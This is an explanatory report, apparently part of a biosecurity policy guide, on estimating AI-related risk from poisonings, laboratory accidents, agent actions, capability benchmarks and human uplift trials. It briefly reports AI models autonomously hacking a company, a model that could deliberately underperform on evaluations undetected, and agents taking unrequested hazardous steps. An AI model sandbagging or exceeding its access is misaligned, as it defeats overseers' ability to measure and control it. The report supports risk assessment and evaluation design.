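The DHS reviewers thought that any detected attack, successful or not, would almost certainly invalidate the attack rate, and that analysts would have to re-estimate the key inputs. They based this on how the United States responded to 11 September, so their evidence concerns defenders more than attackers. Re-estimating after any detected attack is still a sensible rule for the ministry, which should also review its inputs when a war begins or a group changes leaders. If it revised its estimate only when a new AI model did better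 on a test, the estimate would rise with each advance and stay high even after the police broke up the organisation behind most of the group risk.

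## Modelling diffuse misuse and accidents

Apart from the 0.6% a year it assigned to laboratory accidents, the invented ministry has so far estimated only the risk from people who want to cause mass casualties. AI could also contribute to attempts to poison one person, and to accidents. A model of how attackers choose their routes is little use for estimating either. The ministry can instead count small poisonings as they occur, and estimate accidents from how much hazardous work people do and how often it goes wrong.

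### What is on record

Several poisoning cases already involve chatbots. In the Gangbuk motel serial deaths in Seoul, a woman allegedly gave men drinks containing a sedative. Fortune (2026) reports that police upgraded the charge against her after finding that she had asked ChatGPT whether such a mixture could kill. In California, a man who is suing OpenAI alleges that his wife planned to poison him with ChatGPT's help, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026). These are allegations, and neither case shows that the chatbot made a difference. The Seoul suspect allegedly used her own prescription drugs, and a search engine could probably have answered her questions.

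Wrong advice can also harm the person who asked for it. In 2025, doctors writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* described a man who developed bromide poisoning from replacing table salt with a bromide compound after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't confirm what the chatbot had told him.

Existing records are a poor guide to two other harms, and AI's effect on both is unknown. The first comes from reckless amateurs who make or handle something dangerous out of curiosity, without proper containment. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found reports of 712 human infections between 2000 and 2024 but covered only research and clinical laboratories. The second comes from legitimate researchers whom AI leads into riskier work, by suggesting a hazardous experiment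 or making one cheap enough to try. An accident report may not mention where the idea for an experiment came from.

AI agents might also take hazardous steps that nobody requested. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has independently started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The concern comes partly from incidents in other fields, such as OpenAI's models autonomously hacking into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, as The Irish Times notes. An agent with a legitimate research goal and access to an automated laboratory could conceivably take equally unwelcome steps there.

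### Counting small poisonings

If small poisonings occur independently at an average of λ a year, and each has a probability *r* of entering police records, the number of recorded cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*r*. Suppose the police record 60 cases one year and 90 the next. Chance alone would produce a change that large less than 2% of the time, but the ministry can't tell from the police count whether λ rose from 200 to 300 or *r* rose from 30% to 45%.

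A second list of cases can help estimate the total. Suppose hospitals independently record 50 poisonings in the first year, and 15 of those are also in the police records. The police have therefore found 30% of the hospitals' cases. If they found the same share of all cases, their 60 cases are 30% of a total of 200.

| Invented case | Police list | Hospital list | On both lists | Estimated total |
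|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| Second year, if reporting improved | 90 | 80 | 36 | 200 |
| Second year, if poisonings increased | 90 | 80 | 24 | 300 |

Both lists grow by the same amount under either explanation, so only the overlap shows which is right. But if hospitals routinely call the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small. In the first year, 11 shared cases would have given a total of 273, and 19 would have given 158.

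Counting only the cases that involve AI adds another reporting rate, because someone has to look for the chat logs. Suppose the police record 100 poisonings in each of two years. In the first year, 10% of the poisoners consulted a chatbot and the police searched half of the poisoners' devices, so they found 5 AI-linked cases. In the second, 20% consulted a chatbot and the police searched 90% of the devices, so they found 18. AI-linked cases more than tripled while the number of poisonings stayed the same, because some people had switched from search engines to chatbots and the police searched more devices. Publicity could raise the count further by prompting more relatives to come forward and more detectives to check.

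The ministry should therefore watch the total number of poisonings and deaths as well as the AI-linked share. If 200 poisonings a year kill 20 people, they cause as many expected deaths as the ministry's baseline pathogen attack, but its headline figure excludes them because no single case comes near 1,000 deaths.

### Accidents without malice

The ministry can estimate the risk from laboratory accidents by multiplying the amount of hazardous work, the rate of accidental infections, and the chance that an infection spreads widely. It can measure the work in laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year).

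Suppose a laboratory that works with a contagious pathogen has a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection each year, and an infection has a 25% chance of spreading widely. The yearly risk of a widespread outbreak is then 0.05% for one laboratory and 0.5% for ten. If AI makes the research faster and more attractive, and ten more laboratories take it up, the yearly risk rises to 1.0%, even though nobody wants to cause harm and no laboratory has become less careful.

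AI could make each laboratory safer and still increase the total risk. If better advice cut the infection rate by a fifth while work doubled, the yearly risk would be 0.8%. The ministry's existing figure of 0.6% for accidents would correspond to twelve of these laboratories.

### The dispute over laboratory escapes

The invented 0.05% is within a real range that scientists have debated for more than a decade. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the risk of such work on influenza. US records showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.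 They combined this rate with a 5% to 60% chance of global spread and got a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They put the possible death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this kind of research at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, started from the same records. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he calculated that infections at his laboratory would spread beyond the infected worker far less often than once in 33 billion years.

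| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million-fold |

Most of the gap comes from Fouchier's adjustments for safety measures. He first noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and counted risk per worker, with ten workers at his laboratory. These choices lowered the infection rate about 14-fold. He then divided the rate by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for antiviral drugs. He divided the chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the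 viruses were adapted to ferrets.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They also pointed out that many workers in the original records already had vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier was counting that protection twice. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years helps his case less than it seems to, because by the three-over-*n* rule it is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year.

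Fouchier also treated his safety measures as if they failed independently, but quarantine and emergency drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If 10% of exposures go unnoticed, the two together can reduce the risk at most tenfold, even if they work perfectly when an exposure is noticed.

Some accidents bypass the safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. If mistakes like these caused just one escape per million laboratory-years, that rate would still be about 30,000 times Fouchier's highest figure for all routes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) also argues that frequent human error undermines the claim that good laboratory design will prevent escapes.

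Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, objected to judging the research by the risk at a single laboratory. If each of 30 laboratories has a yearly escape probability *p*, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^300. This is 45% if *p* is 0.2%, the figure from the American records. It is 5.8% if *p* is 0.02%, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices, and 0.03% if *p* is Fouchier's one in a million.

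Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, all with strict safety practices. Counting six laboratories instead of 30 would lower the 45% to 11%, so the number of laboratories matters much less than the disputed escape rate. He accepted that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, and that vaccines weren't readily available for some of the viruses.

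Fouchier's laboratory may well be much safer than average, but his total isn't a credible estimate of the overall chance of an escape. The ministry would do better to start from Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and perhaps lower it tenfold for the most careful laboratories. That range is also weak, because it is based on four infections. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, so the true infection rate is probably higher than the recorded one.

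The chance of spread is also uncertain. None of the 11 infections that American laboratories of all levels reported from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). But none involved a virus, so they are a poor guide to influenza. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pathogen like the original COVID-19 virus and found that one infected worker led to an outbreak of at least 50 people 42% of the time. It also cites a later estimate by Klotz of about a 2.5% pandemic risk over five years from 14 laboratories. That works out at roughly 0.04% per laboratory-year, close to the ministry's invented figure.

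### Hazardous steps by AI agents

The ministry can treat unrequested actions by agents as another kind of accident. It needs the number of projects that agents run, the share in which an agent takes a hazardous step, and the chance that the step gets past human checks and causes harm.

Suppose agents run 100,000 biology projects a year, and a developer reviews 30,000 of them without finding a hazardous step. The true rate of projects with a hazardous step could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or ten a year. If a person must approve every physical step and catches 90% of the hazardous ones, up to one such project a year would get through, though it might well do no damage. Removing that approval would raise the risk tenfold, even if the model stayed the same.

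The review also has to cover agents' software use, code and data access. The Frontier Model Forum argues that monitoring agents should differ from monitoring chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread across all three and not appear in any single prompt and reply.

### When nobody knows the intent

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who they said was trying to produce the toxin ricin. According to Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), he had used search engines and ChatGPT for research. His plan and target were still unclear that month (ThePrint, *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, 2025). Federal investigators later alleged a conspiracy to poison people in public places on behalf of Islamic State (Hindustan Times, *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*). The doctor's lawyer told The Indian Express that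 someone had lured him into the castor oil business and that he had no ricin in his possession (*From invisible life to national probe*).

A keeper who had to classify this case immediately might have called it a terrorist attack, a small poisoning or no offence at all. A charge sheet gives the prosecution's account, so it doesn't settle the matter. Intent is often unclear because the same materials and questions can serve several purposes, and suspects have reasons to lie. Outsiders face a similar problem with the five cases of possible weapons work that Anthropic published.

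The ministry can instead divide a case between categories. Suppose its own police arrest someone in unclear circumstances, and analysts give a 40% chance that the suspect planned a mass attack, 30% that the target was one person, 20% that this was a reckless experiment and 10% that there was no hazardous purpose. The case adds 0.4 to the expected number of planned mass attacks, 0.3 to small poisonings and 0.2 to reckless experiments. If ten similar cases occurred and the ministry put each in its most likely category, it would record ten planned mass attacks, although it should expect only about four.

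New evidence can change the shares. For example, chat logs about one named person might raise the middle figure from 30% to 80% and lower the other three so that the total stays at 100%. A Monte Carlo simulation can pick a category for each case on every run, so that doubt about intent widens the final range. The estimate also needs a separate probability that AI made any difference, because a suspect can consult a chatbot and learn nothing useful.

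### Adding the streams together

Once each event is assigned to a single stream, the ministry can keep a separate rate for each stream and add the rates at the end. For example, if a terrorist accidentally infects himself while preparing an attack, the ministry could count the outbreak under attackers, since it would not have happened without the plot.

| Stream | Invented yearly figure | What moves it |
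|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers and very small groups, with AI and safeguards | 0.15% | Number of capable people, willingness to attack, help from AI, failures of safeguards |
| Larger organisations | 0.1% | Aims, money and members of a few groups |
| State programmes | 0.2% | Wars and government decisions |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.6% | Amount of hazardous work, infection rate, speed of detection |
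| Reckless amateurs | Not estimated | Number of people working without supervision, quality of safety advice |
| Unrequested actions by agents | Not estimated | Access to laboratories, human approval of physical steps |
| Small poisonings, including wrong advice | 200 cases, 20 deaths | Number of poisonings; reporting changes only the recorded count |

The four percentages add up to a 1.05% chance per year of an outbreak or attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The small poisonings don't belong in that sum, because they are small events whose number is nearly certain, but the ministry can include them with the other streams in a total of expected deaths.

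The table also shows that an estimate limited to attackers could miss most of AI's effect. Help for lone attackers adds 0.05 percentage points, from 0.10% to 0.15%. A one-tenth increase in hazardous laboratory work due to AI would add 0.06 points. This comparison depends heavily on the invented 0.6%, which is a good reason to find out how much hazardous work AI is generating.

Using published figures can lead to double counting. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts with an estimate that research on potential pandemic pathogens in the United States has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. If the ministry used that range as its accident rate and then added its own figures for attackers, it would count some misuse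 twice.

### Safeguards that do little for accidents

Developers block suspicious questions, vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for abuse. These measures may stop some poisoners and discourage some amateurs, although a determined amateur might go ahead without the safety advice a model could have given. They do little to prevent accidents in established laboratories, because a qualified researcher with a legitimate project should pass every check. Vetting could increase hazardous work if it gives the most capable models to the people best equipped to use them.

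Reducing accidents takes measures inside the laboratory, such as stricter review of hazardous experiments and routine testing of staff. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, weekly testing lowered the chance that one infection would lead to an outbreak from 42% to between 20% and 30%, depending on the quality of the tests and how quickly infected workers isolated. Their model leaves out false positives, which could make frequent testing harder to sustain. If the same proportional reduction applied to the ministry's twenty laboratories, their yearly risk would fall from 1.0% to between 0.5% and 0.7%. A fall to 0.5% would cancel out the effect of doubling the work.

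## Using capability tests as indicators

The invented ministry assumes that a new model without safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 15%. Nobody can observe that 15%, but developers and outside evaluators publish test scores with many new models. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. Before the ministry can use a score, it has to decide which number in its risk model the score could change.

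SecureBio designs each test to measure one capability and combines several to cover one route to harm, as Cai explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025). The table matches common kinds of test with the parameters in Righetti's model.

| What the test measures | Parameter it could move |
|---|---|
| Advice on failed experiments | Laboratory success, mainly among people with some training |
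| Laboratory tasks on a computer | Laboratory success; for groups, the number of specialists they need |
| Use of biological tools | Chance that a release causes an epidemic; deaths |
| Quality of written attack plans | Success outside the laboratory |

No benchmark measures how many people are willing to attack.

### Virology questions and laboratory tasks

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, mostly troubleshooting. Some include images, and the test-taker has to select every correct answer. The test covers methods that could be used to cause harm but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties.

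In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that later model. GPT-6 Astra then scored about 58%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%.

The questions are unusually hard, and a virologist at work can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague, so these scores don't mean that the newest model is nearly three times as good as a virologist.

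Small score differences between models are also hard to interpret. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score with a margin of 0.3 points, which presumably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions were a random sample of virology problems, the choice of questions would add a standard error of about 2.8 points. The three-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore weak evidence of better troubleshooting in general, although comparing the two models question by question would be more precise.

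*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models can carry out tasks. It gave eight models software tools and ten attempts at each of three tasks, two in DNA design and one in programming a laboratory robot. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.94, 0.78 and 1.00. Every model beat the median expert on every task that it didn't largely refuse.

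The comparison probably favors the models, because every task required code. Biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, and some of those tested made programming errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the task on which experts averaged 0.22 may be the most relevant to biosecurity, because it has no published method and depends more on biological creativity. SecureBio also cautions that the results do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

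The three tasks represent steps along one possible route to harm, but multiplying their scores doesn't give the probability of completing all three, because the scores include partial credit. For example, a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the designs would work.

### One score from many tests

In 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard with more than a dozen measures and a combined score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That method assigns each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

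1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0, a hard test has difficulty 3, and both have slope 1.

| Invented model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Middle | 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Late | 5 | 99% | 88% |

Between the middle and late models, scores on the easy test rise by only one point, but scores on the hard test still improve clearly. The method can also place a model that has taken only one of the tests, which helps when evaluators replace old tests with new ones.

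Comparing scores requires identical test settings. SecureBio runs every model through a standard process, so a difference in scores should reflect the models. Without identical settings, a difference in tools can look like a difference in ability, as with the GPT-6 Astra score that OpenAI had to correct. Tests with similar names can differ even more. The virology troubleshooting test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 350 questions from SecureBio and a human average of 40%. A score of 45% would be five percentage points above that average but twice the expert average on the 322-question test.

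A rising index shows that models are improving at whatever the tests have in common, but not how much a user gains. Its units have no fixed meaning, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged. The index can also hide mixed results, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain in virology and loss in molecular biology. Even its direction can mislead, because some newer models score below older ones from the same family due to refusing more questions, as SecureBio points out.

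### When refusals reverse a ranking

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. The older one answers every question and gets 60 right. The newer one refuses 50 and gets 40 of the other 50 right.

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 60% | 80% |
| Counts them as right | 60% | 90% |

The newer model looks weaker if refusals count as wrong and stronger if the evaluator leaves them out. Its true score on the full test could be from 40% to 90%. The 80% figure is right only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. If those were harder and it would have got only 15 right, its true score is 55%, and the older model is better.

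The same thing happens with real scores. On one ABC-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the attempts it didn't refuse, the best of the eight models. But it refused 58% of attempts, and counting those as zero lowers its score to 0.42 and its rank to sixth, behind two open-weight models.

Deciding what counts as a refusal is difficult. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the model sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative and then gave much of the answer anyway. On one task it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points. Excluding those runs would leave no score for that task, while counting them as zero would miss help that a user could have received.

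The best solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had access to a version without external filters or learned refusals. When no such version is available, the ministry should record both extremes and compare models on the questions they all answered. It should also track the refusal rate separately, as evidence about safeguards.

### Saturation, weak prompting and missing chemistry

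Saturation is easy to recognise because the best models all score near the top of a test, and the gaps between them become smaller than the measurement error. Two of the eight models had perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task, so that task can no longer be used to compare those two. Comparisons with experts can saturate much sooner. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the virology test, which already put it in the 100th percentile of experts, so the percentile couldn't reflect the later rise to 61%.

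Weak prompting can make a capable model look incapable. The usual sign is that scores jump when evaluators change the instructions or tools but not the model. Liu and colleagues found that detailed hints helped earlier models, while later ones did better with simpler instructions. An evaluator who kept the old wording for consistency would have understated recent progress. Liu and colleagues also ran a laboratory check in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a robot and a person passed error messages back to the model. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation, where the model often failed to check its work thoroughly.

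A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI says that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. More careful prompting may not solve this problem.

The tests described so far all cover biology. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a common public benchmark, includes chemistry, but with 408 questions compared with 1,273 for biology. Because developers often give one verdict for both fields, a reader may assume that strong biological testing covers chemistry too. Unless the ministry finds a suitable chemistry test, it should write "no current indicator" next to the chemical threat model in its records.

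### Whether developers' tests measure the risk

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biorisk evaluations of eight AI companies. Four had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Among the rest, the most common public benchmarks were the virology test, parts of a general biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Models had largely saturated the last two by June 2025. Ho and Berg considered the virology test much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down.

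Developers had published too few details about most of the other evaluations to say much about them. Anthropic, which had disclosed more than most, set one threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have had to score 125% to reach the threshold. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores.

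Ho and Berg's main objection is that the tests leave out physical obstacles, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, but they conclude that the evaluations aren't strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons. Even so, they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations couldn't rule out the danger.

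They also argue that a low score is more informative than a high one. Suppose a model that could help an attacker has a 95% chance of beating the experts on a test, and a model that couldn't has a 60% chance. A score above the experts' multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 1.6, while a score below theirs divides the odds by eight. The argument is good if the evaluators got the model's best work. If the model refused, had poor instructions or deliberately underperformed, a low score is much less reassuring.

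### A decision rule set in advance

Benchmarks don't establish how large an improvement should count as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding this before a study begins. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tried the rule on an unnamed pre-release model with more than 500 volunteers, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. The volunteers wrote hypothetical attack plans, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

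In each domain, one group planned with the model and another with only internet search. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This gave the researchers two comparisons:

- **Creating a plan:** they compared plans written with the model from the start with all the first-day plans written without it. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test puts every score in order and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain.
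- **Improving a plan:** they compared the third group's plans before and after revision. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

The core criterion, "material uplift", requires at least one measure to pass in both comparisons. To pass, a measure must show a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests (with 20 tests, each must meet a 0.25% level). Its average must also rise by at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. An overall finding of uplift also requires the plans to pass further checks, such as specialists rating at least 10% of them as showing expert-level instruction.

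Only the radiological plans met the core criterion. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest. The biological plans showed no material uplift, although specialists rated 19% of those written with the model as expert-level. The share was 69% for chemical plans, but they didn't meet the core criterion either. This difference is a good reason not to use biology scores in place of chemistry tests.

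The framework's main contribution is a written rule that researchers can't adjust after seeing the results, but the rule has weaknesses as a source for a standing estimate. The technical specialists gave the biological plans written with AI an average 7% chance of delivering the agent. If plans without AI had a 3.5% chance, the model would have doubled the risk, but the rise of 3.5 points would be too small to count under the rule. The ministry would want to know about that doubling, so it should ask for the size of each difference and its range of uncertainty, as well as the verdict.

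The comparison for improved plans also has no group that revised its work without AI, so some of the gain could come from the extra day. Requiring a pass on both comparisons helps guard against this but makes the study more likely to miss a real effect.

The specialists' probabilities also need checking. For chemical plans, the technical reviewers put both the chance of delivering a weapon and the chance of mass casualties at 11%, which implies that every delivered weapon would cause mass casualties. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues used, attackers released an agent in 214 chemical plots, and only 11 of those caused 100 or more casualties.

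### Admitting, weighting and retiring an indicator

The ministry can keep a register of indicators and complete each entry before it sees the next model's score. For each test, it records the threat model and parameter that the result could affect, the test settings, the human comparison group, how it will treat refusals, and what result would change the estimate. It leaves out any test where no plausible result would change the estimate.

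Developers' reports don't always contain enough information for this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should disclose, including what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare three companies' reports with the standard and conclude that none met it in full. The ministry could still use an incompletely documented test, but give it less weight and note what is missing.

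The weight limits how far a test can move a parameter. Suppose the ministry allows virology scores to shift its 15% chance of success by up to three percentage points in either direction. A very strong result would raise that chance to 18%. With the same safeguards, the remaining risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.17% a year, a small change compared with the range of 0.02% to 1%. If trials with human participants show that higher scores lead to more successful laboratory work, the ministry can raise the limit.

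Similar tests should be given one combined weight in the estimate. SecureBio modelled its molecular biology and human pathogen tests on its virology test, so a model may do well on all three for the same reason. If each result alone justified multiplying the odds of danger by 1.5, treating the three as independent would multiply the odds by about 3.4. If all three measured the same ability, the correct factor would still be 1.5.

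The ministry should retire a test when the leading models' scores are within measurement error of one another for two releases in a row, or when the questions have leaked into training data. Before retiring it, the ministry should run the old test and its replacement on the same set of models, so that it doesn't mistake a change of test for a change in capability. Retiring a test shouldn't lower the estimate, because the models can still do whatever earned them high scores on it.

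A harder format can keep a test useful for longer. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols from LAB-Bench and required written answers. Models had largely saturated the original version by June 2025, but two months later every model OpenAI reported on scored below the median PhD scientist's score of 42% on the written version.

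## Using trials that measure how much AI helps people

The hypothetical ministry let virology scores change its 15% estimate of the chance of success by no more than three percentage points, because a high score doesn't show what a person can do with the model. Researchers measure that with an uplift trial, in which they give two groups the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare how many people in each succeed.

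In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit people with similar training, such as students. The control group can usually search the internet and watch videos but can't use AI. Both groups do a harmless task that needs many of the same skills as the dangerous one.

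McCaslin and colleagues think these trials reflect real-world risk more closely than benchmarks do. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the model's answer is wrong and carry out the instructions by hand.

The term "uplift" can mislead, because a trial may find that AI makes no difference or makes people perform worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main label for that reason.

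### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no technical guidance from staff.

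After everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, 77 people were randomly assigned to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The internet group had search engines, textbooks and videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

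The trial had five tasks. Three of them represented the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed it. The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

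| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

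A risk model built from the single-task success rates would have been wrong. Multiplying the three core rates gives about 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, which suggests that AI raised success by two thirds. The actual rates of completing all three tasks were several times higher than these estimates, and the rate with AI was slightly lower than the rate without. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because nobody could try virus production before mastering cell culture. The ministry should therefore ask for the rate at which people complete a whole sequence whenever a trial reports one.

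Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Applying the 1.42 to each of the three tasks and multiplying would wrongly give a 2.9-fold increase. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

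The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks that the paper tracks (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). The steps follow one another, so an early lead carries over to later ones and the count overstates the strength of the evidence. The lead could still matter for real attackers, because Righetti expects most successes to come from people who persist for a year or more. The trial couldn't show whether participants who had got further after eight weeks would eventually have finished.

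### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

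The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need for 80% power in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, assuming the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%.

| True rate with AI | Increase | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 1.5 times | 1,090 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 times | 100 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. This lowers the number of people needed to detect a doubling to about 250 per group, still more than three times as many as they had.

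The main result is therefore weak evidence against AI having doubled the completion rate. If we choose the best-fitting baseline rate for each hypothesis, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if AI had no effect as if it doubled the completion rate, and about seven times as probable as if it tripled the rate.

The trial gives stronger evidence about large absolute gains. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the 10-point rise that Righetti, who also helped lead the trial, requires of an "AI Lab Coach". However, the trial used different tasks and gave people less time than Righetti's definition specifies.

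The result surprised many experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' risk estimates converged after they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts.

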